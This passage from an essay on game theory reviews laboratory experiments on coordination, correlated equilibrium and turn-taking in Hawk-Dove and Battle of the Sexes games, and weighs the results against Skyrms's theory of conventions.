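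The rules may have made committing to the device even less attractive. As Skyrms describes them, if only one player committed, the other saw what the device recommended before choosing. A player who used that information well would average 4, more than she could get by committing. Under this rule, joint commitment isn't an equilibrium, so the experiment was a harsher test than the theory requires. Skyrms also suspects that the Nash equilibrium in this game is "too nice", since players can find it just by ruling out bad actions. He would like to see the experiment repeated in a game whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed.

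### Symbols with no meaning

Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, compared advice with a meaningless cue. Two players, Red and Blue, each chose X or Y. If both chose X, Red got 9 and Blue got 3, and if both chose Y, these payoffs were reversed. If they chose differently, both got nothing.

Economists call this game Battle of the Sexes and usually treat it separately from Hawk–Dove, but if we describe the actions as insisting on one's own favourite and giving way, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, as in Hawk–Dove. Unlike in Hawk–Dove, two players who both give way get nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, players who randomize independently insist three-quarters of the time, coordinate in 37.5% of rounds and average 2.25. Players who follow a public coin toss average 6.

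The subjects, 214 undergraduates in Hong Kong, played for 60 rounds. Before each round, a computer announced X or Y to both players in some pairs, showed both players an at sign or a hash sign in others, and showed nothing to the rest. The instructions never suggested using the announcements. Some subjects kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners within a group of three Reds and three Blues. The table shows how often they coordinated.

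| Announcement | Changing partners, all rounds | Changing partners, last ten | Same partner, all rounds | Same partner, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 91% | 99% | 86% | 88% |
| Meaningless symbol | 58% | 67% | 92% | 100% |
| None | 55% | 60% | 87% | 80% |

With changing partners, explicit announcements worked almost perfectly. On average across the nine groups, the symbols did not work significantly better than no announcement. But by the last ten rounds, five of the groups had linked the symbols to actions. In three of them the at sign had come to mean X, and in the other two, Y. One of the five coordinated every time in those rounds, and the other four did so between 50% and 73% of the time.

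Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Skyrms's argument. Nobody told the subjects what the symbols were for. People who kept changing partners still came to share a rule, and different groups settled on opposite rules, as one would expect if only history favours one over the other. But the evidence is modest, because four groups found no rule and most of the rest followed theirs unreliably. Subjects also didn't have to work out which cue to notice, since the experimenters put one of two symbols on an otherwise plain screen before every round. Duffy and colleagues mention market experiments in which people ignored random announcements unless a clear precedent connected them to actions.

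Fixed partners did much better with the symbols. Six of the eight pairs used them, the other two ignored them and took turns, and all eight coordinated in each of the last ten rounds. Seven of the nine fixed pairs who saw X or Y also followed the announcement, so most pairs used whatever announcement they had. Turn-taking was the usual solution only for pairs who saw no announcement. Skyrms, however, writes that players with fixed partners learned to ignore all recommendations and took turns. Correcting this helps his account of convention, because pairs who could have taken turns often adopted an arbitrary cue instead.

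### Roles as cues

In the groups with changing partners and no announcement, the only difference between partners that subjects could use to coordinate was colour. Each subject stayed Red or Blue for all 60 rounds and always met someone of the other colour. In five of the nine groups, play looked like independent mixing. In the other four, the Reds got their favourite outcome in between 54% and 84% of rounds, and the Blues got theirs in at most 8%.

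In these four groups, one side learned to insist and the other to give way, roughly as the theory of two populations predicts. In the most one-sided group, the Reds averaged about 7.6 and the Blues about 2.5. Even the Blues did slightly better than they would have by mixing, as happens when a convention divides up jobs that people would otherwise both try for.

Duffy and Feltovich's subjects also behaved a little like this in the rounds without advice. Overall, 16% of meetings were between two Hawks, 50% were between a Hawk and a Dove, and 34% were between two Doves, very close to the 16%, 48% and 36% that independent mixing would give. But in nine of the sixteen sessions, play leaned towards one role choosing Hawk and the other Dove. Column players chose Hawk more often in six of those sessions, and row players did in three.

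Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman tested the theory directly in 2011 by having people play Hawk–Dove in one population and in two. With one population, according to the experiment's *Online Appendices* (2023), the share of Hawk play settled at the mixed equilibrium's value of two-thirds. With two populations, play moved towards one population playing Hawk and the other Dove. Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Yanis Varoufakis had found a similar pattern in 2002, when they gave players red and blue labels unrelated to the payoffs and one colour came to play Hawk against the other.

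Here people adopted a cue that nobody had advised them to use, in the kind of conflict that Skyrms writes about. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, though, the same people kept the cue throughout, so the convention favoured them in every round. Only the few groups that learned to use the symbols provide laboratory evidence that strangers will spontaneously adopt a cue that gives everyone a turn, as order of arrival does.

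### Watching one's own regret

Friedman and colleagues removed the cue and asked whether people could reach a correlated equilibrium by learning from regret. The 274 subjects took part online through an Australian university. Each played eight games of 50 rounds, with the same partner throughout a game and a change of partner between games. Half the subjects played a version of Hawk–Dove in which a Hawk facing a Dove got 600 and the Dove got 200, two Doves got 500 each, and two Hawks got 100 each.

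Two bars on the screen helped players compare their actions. In some sessions, the bars showed what a player's current action had earned and what the other action would have earned in the same rounds, which is close to the information regret matching uses. In other sessions, they showed only the average each action had actually earned. Some players saw little besides the bars and their own past choices and payoffs, while others also saw their payoff table and everything their partner did.

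The table shows how often each kind of meeting occurred in the last 30 rounds of a game.

| Other information | What the bars showed | Two Hawks | One of each | Two Doves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | What the other action would have earned | 7% | 85% | 7% |
| Little | Actual averages | 12% | 49% | 39% |
| Full | What the other action would have earned | 17% | 26% | 58% |
| Full | Actual averages | 23% | 34% | 44% |

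The figures in the first row pool many pairs. In most of the pairs, one player pressed nearly all the time and the other yielded, which is a plain Nash equilibrium with payoffs of 600 and 200. Players who use regret matching often reach it in game A. Pooled, the results resemble a correlated equilibrium because the row player pressed alone in 40% of rounds and the column player in 45%, almost the pattern a fair coin would produce. When Friedman and colleagues simulated learners who responded to regret as their subjects had, a Hawk met a Dove in 96% of rounds.

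Pooling the pairs is also misleading in the second row, which is the closest of the four to the one-third device. Many of those pairs yielded to each other round after round, and the payoffs of the others were scattered.

Players with full information yielded to each other most of all. That isn't a correlated equilibrium, because either player could have earned 600 instead of 500 by not yielding. They evidently tolerated the regret. In seven of the eight treatments across both games, players were more likely to switch actions the more they regretted the one they had taken. The exception was the treatment in which both players in a pair yielded 58% of the time.

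The other half of the subjects played a game by Moulin and Vial that does not allow such collusion. Each player has three actions. If the players' actions match in a certain way, both get nothing. Otherwise, one gets 200 and the other gets 100. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random, which gives them nothing a third of the time and an average of 100 each. A correlated equilibrium that avoids the outcomes where both get nothing pays each player an average of 150.

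These pairs reached a worthless outcome in only about 15% of rounds when the bars showed what other actions would have earned, compared with about 21% when the bars showed actual averages. Full information made almost no difference. In the treatment with the best results, 43% of the pairs had average payoffs that a correlated equilibrium could produce, compared with the 11% that Friedman and colleagues would expect by chance.

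Independent mixing can't explain this result, and neither can an average of several Nash equilibria, because the game has only one. People gained some of the benefit of correlation without a cue, advice or conversation. But a computer calculated their regrets for them, and they needed the same partner for 50 rounds. As with regret matching, we can't tell from the frequencies whether a pair shared any rule.

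### How people learn to take turns

In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, nine pairs played together throughout and saw no announcement. Seven of them took turns. Most switched every round, and two pairs coordinated in all 60 rounds. In one pair, each player got her favourite outcome for about 30 rounds in a row.

None of the simple learning rules considered so far leads people to do this. Regret matching gets stuck in game A as soon as neither player has any regret. Fictitious play fails because each player keeps a single count of the other's past actions and so can't notice their order.

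Suppose she plays game B with someone who alternates between Hawk and Dove, starting with Hawk. She never learns the pattern, however long he continues. After every odd-numbered round she has seen one more Hawk than Dove, so she expects another Hawk and plays Dove, but he plays Dove too. After every even-numbered round she has seen equal numbers of each and has no idea what to expect.

A player could do better by keeping separate counts of what followed each outcome. *Conditional Universal Consistency* gives the example of a player who must predict a sequence that alternates between heads and tails. If she goes by the overall frequencies, she will be right half the time. If she sorts past rounds by the outcome just before them, she will see that each outcome was always followed by the other, and she can be right every time.

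In *Learning to Take Turns*, Vanderschraaf and Skyrms (2003) studied what they considered the simplest extension of fictitious play that can recognise patterns, and showed how players who use it can start taking turns spontaneously. A version that keeps a separate count for each possible outcome of the previous round is easy to follow in game B. When a player's count for the current situation is empty or level, she is indifferent and tosses a coin.

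Suppose the row player presses and the column player yields, and in the next round they happen to swap. The row player has now seen the column player press after this outcome, and the column player has seen the row player yield. The next time the outcome occurs, each will expect the other to do the same again, so the row player will yield and the column player will press. This second swap strengthens both expectations. If chance also leads them to swap back after the reverse outcome, they will take turns from then on.

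But the coins could just as well have made the players repeat their actions, and then they would have learned to keep repeating them. They end up taking turns only if they swap after both outcomes before they settle into repeating either, which happens one time in four. Otherwise one of them presses forever. With a single count, players who start level could only end up with one of them pressing forever, because the first time one presses and the other yields, each has reason to do the same again.

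Simple learners that condition on the last round can arrive at turn-taking, but they usually don't. Seven of the nine human pairs did, well above the learners' rate of a quarter. People probably already have the idea from taking turns at other things, and it appeals to anyone who wants an even split. The experiment shows that pairs can establish turn-taking without talking, but it isn't strong evidence that they do so by the kind of blind adjustment that Vanderschraaf and Skyrms modelled.

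### Whether turn-taking is a correlated equilibrium

Skyrms describes taking turns as a "learnable approximation" to a correlated equilibrium. One could instead see it as a deal between people who will meet again, like those that sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

We can tell the two apart by asking what a player would do if she knew the current round was the last. Suppose Red and Blue take turns, and in the final round it is Blue's turn to get her favourite. Red gets 3 if he gives way and nothing if he insists, so giving way is his best reply even without fear of retaliation or hope of a turn in the next round. The same is true in every earlier round. By contrast, in the pairs in Friedman and colleagues' experiment who both yielded, each player could gain 100 by pressing in the final round, so only the prospect of further rounds, or goodwill, could keep them yielding.

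By this test, turn-taking is a correlated equilibrium. The round number, or the memory of who got her way last time, serves as a public cue, and each player does strictly best by following it as long as the other does. Swapping the odd and even rounds would work just as well, so a pair that takes turns has a correlated convention in the sense used here. The one formal difference is that the cue isn't random. The even split comes from strict alternation rather than probabilities, which matters to people who play only a limited number of rounds. In one of Duffy and colleagues' pairs, the symbols gave the same player her favourite in eight of the last ten rounds, whereas turn-taking would have given each player hers in five.

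The repeated game still matters in two ways. Players who go by what happened last time need to know what to do after a mistake, such as a round in which both insisted, and the theory of a single game doesn't cover this. Repetition also gives players other options. In Duffy and colleagues' game, two players who both give way get nothing, so taking turns is the best a pair can do. In Friedman and colleagues' Hawk–Dove game, taking turns would give each player 400 on average, while both giving way gives each 500. That is probably why people took turns in the first experiment and colluded in the second.
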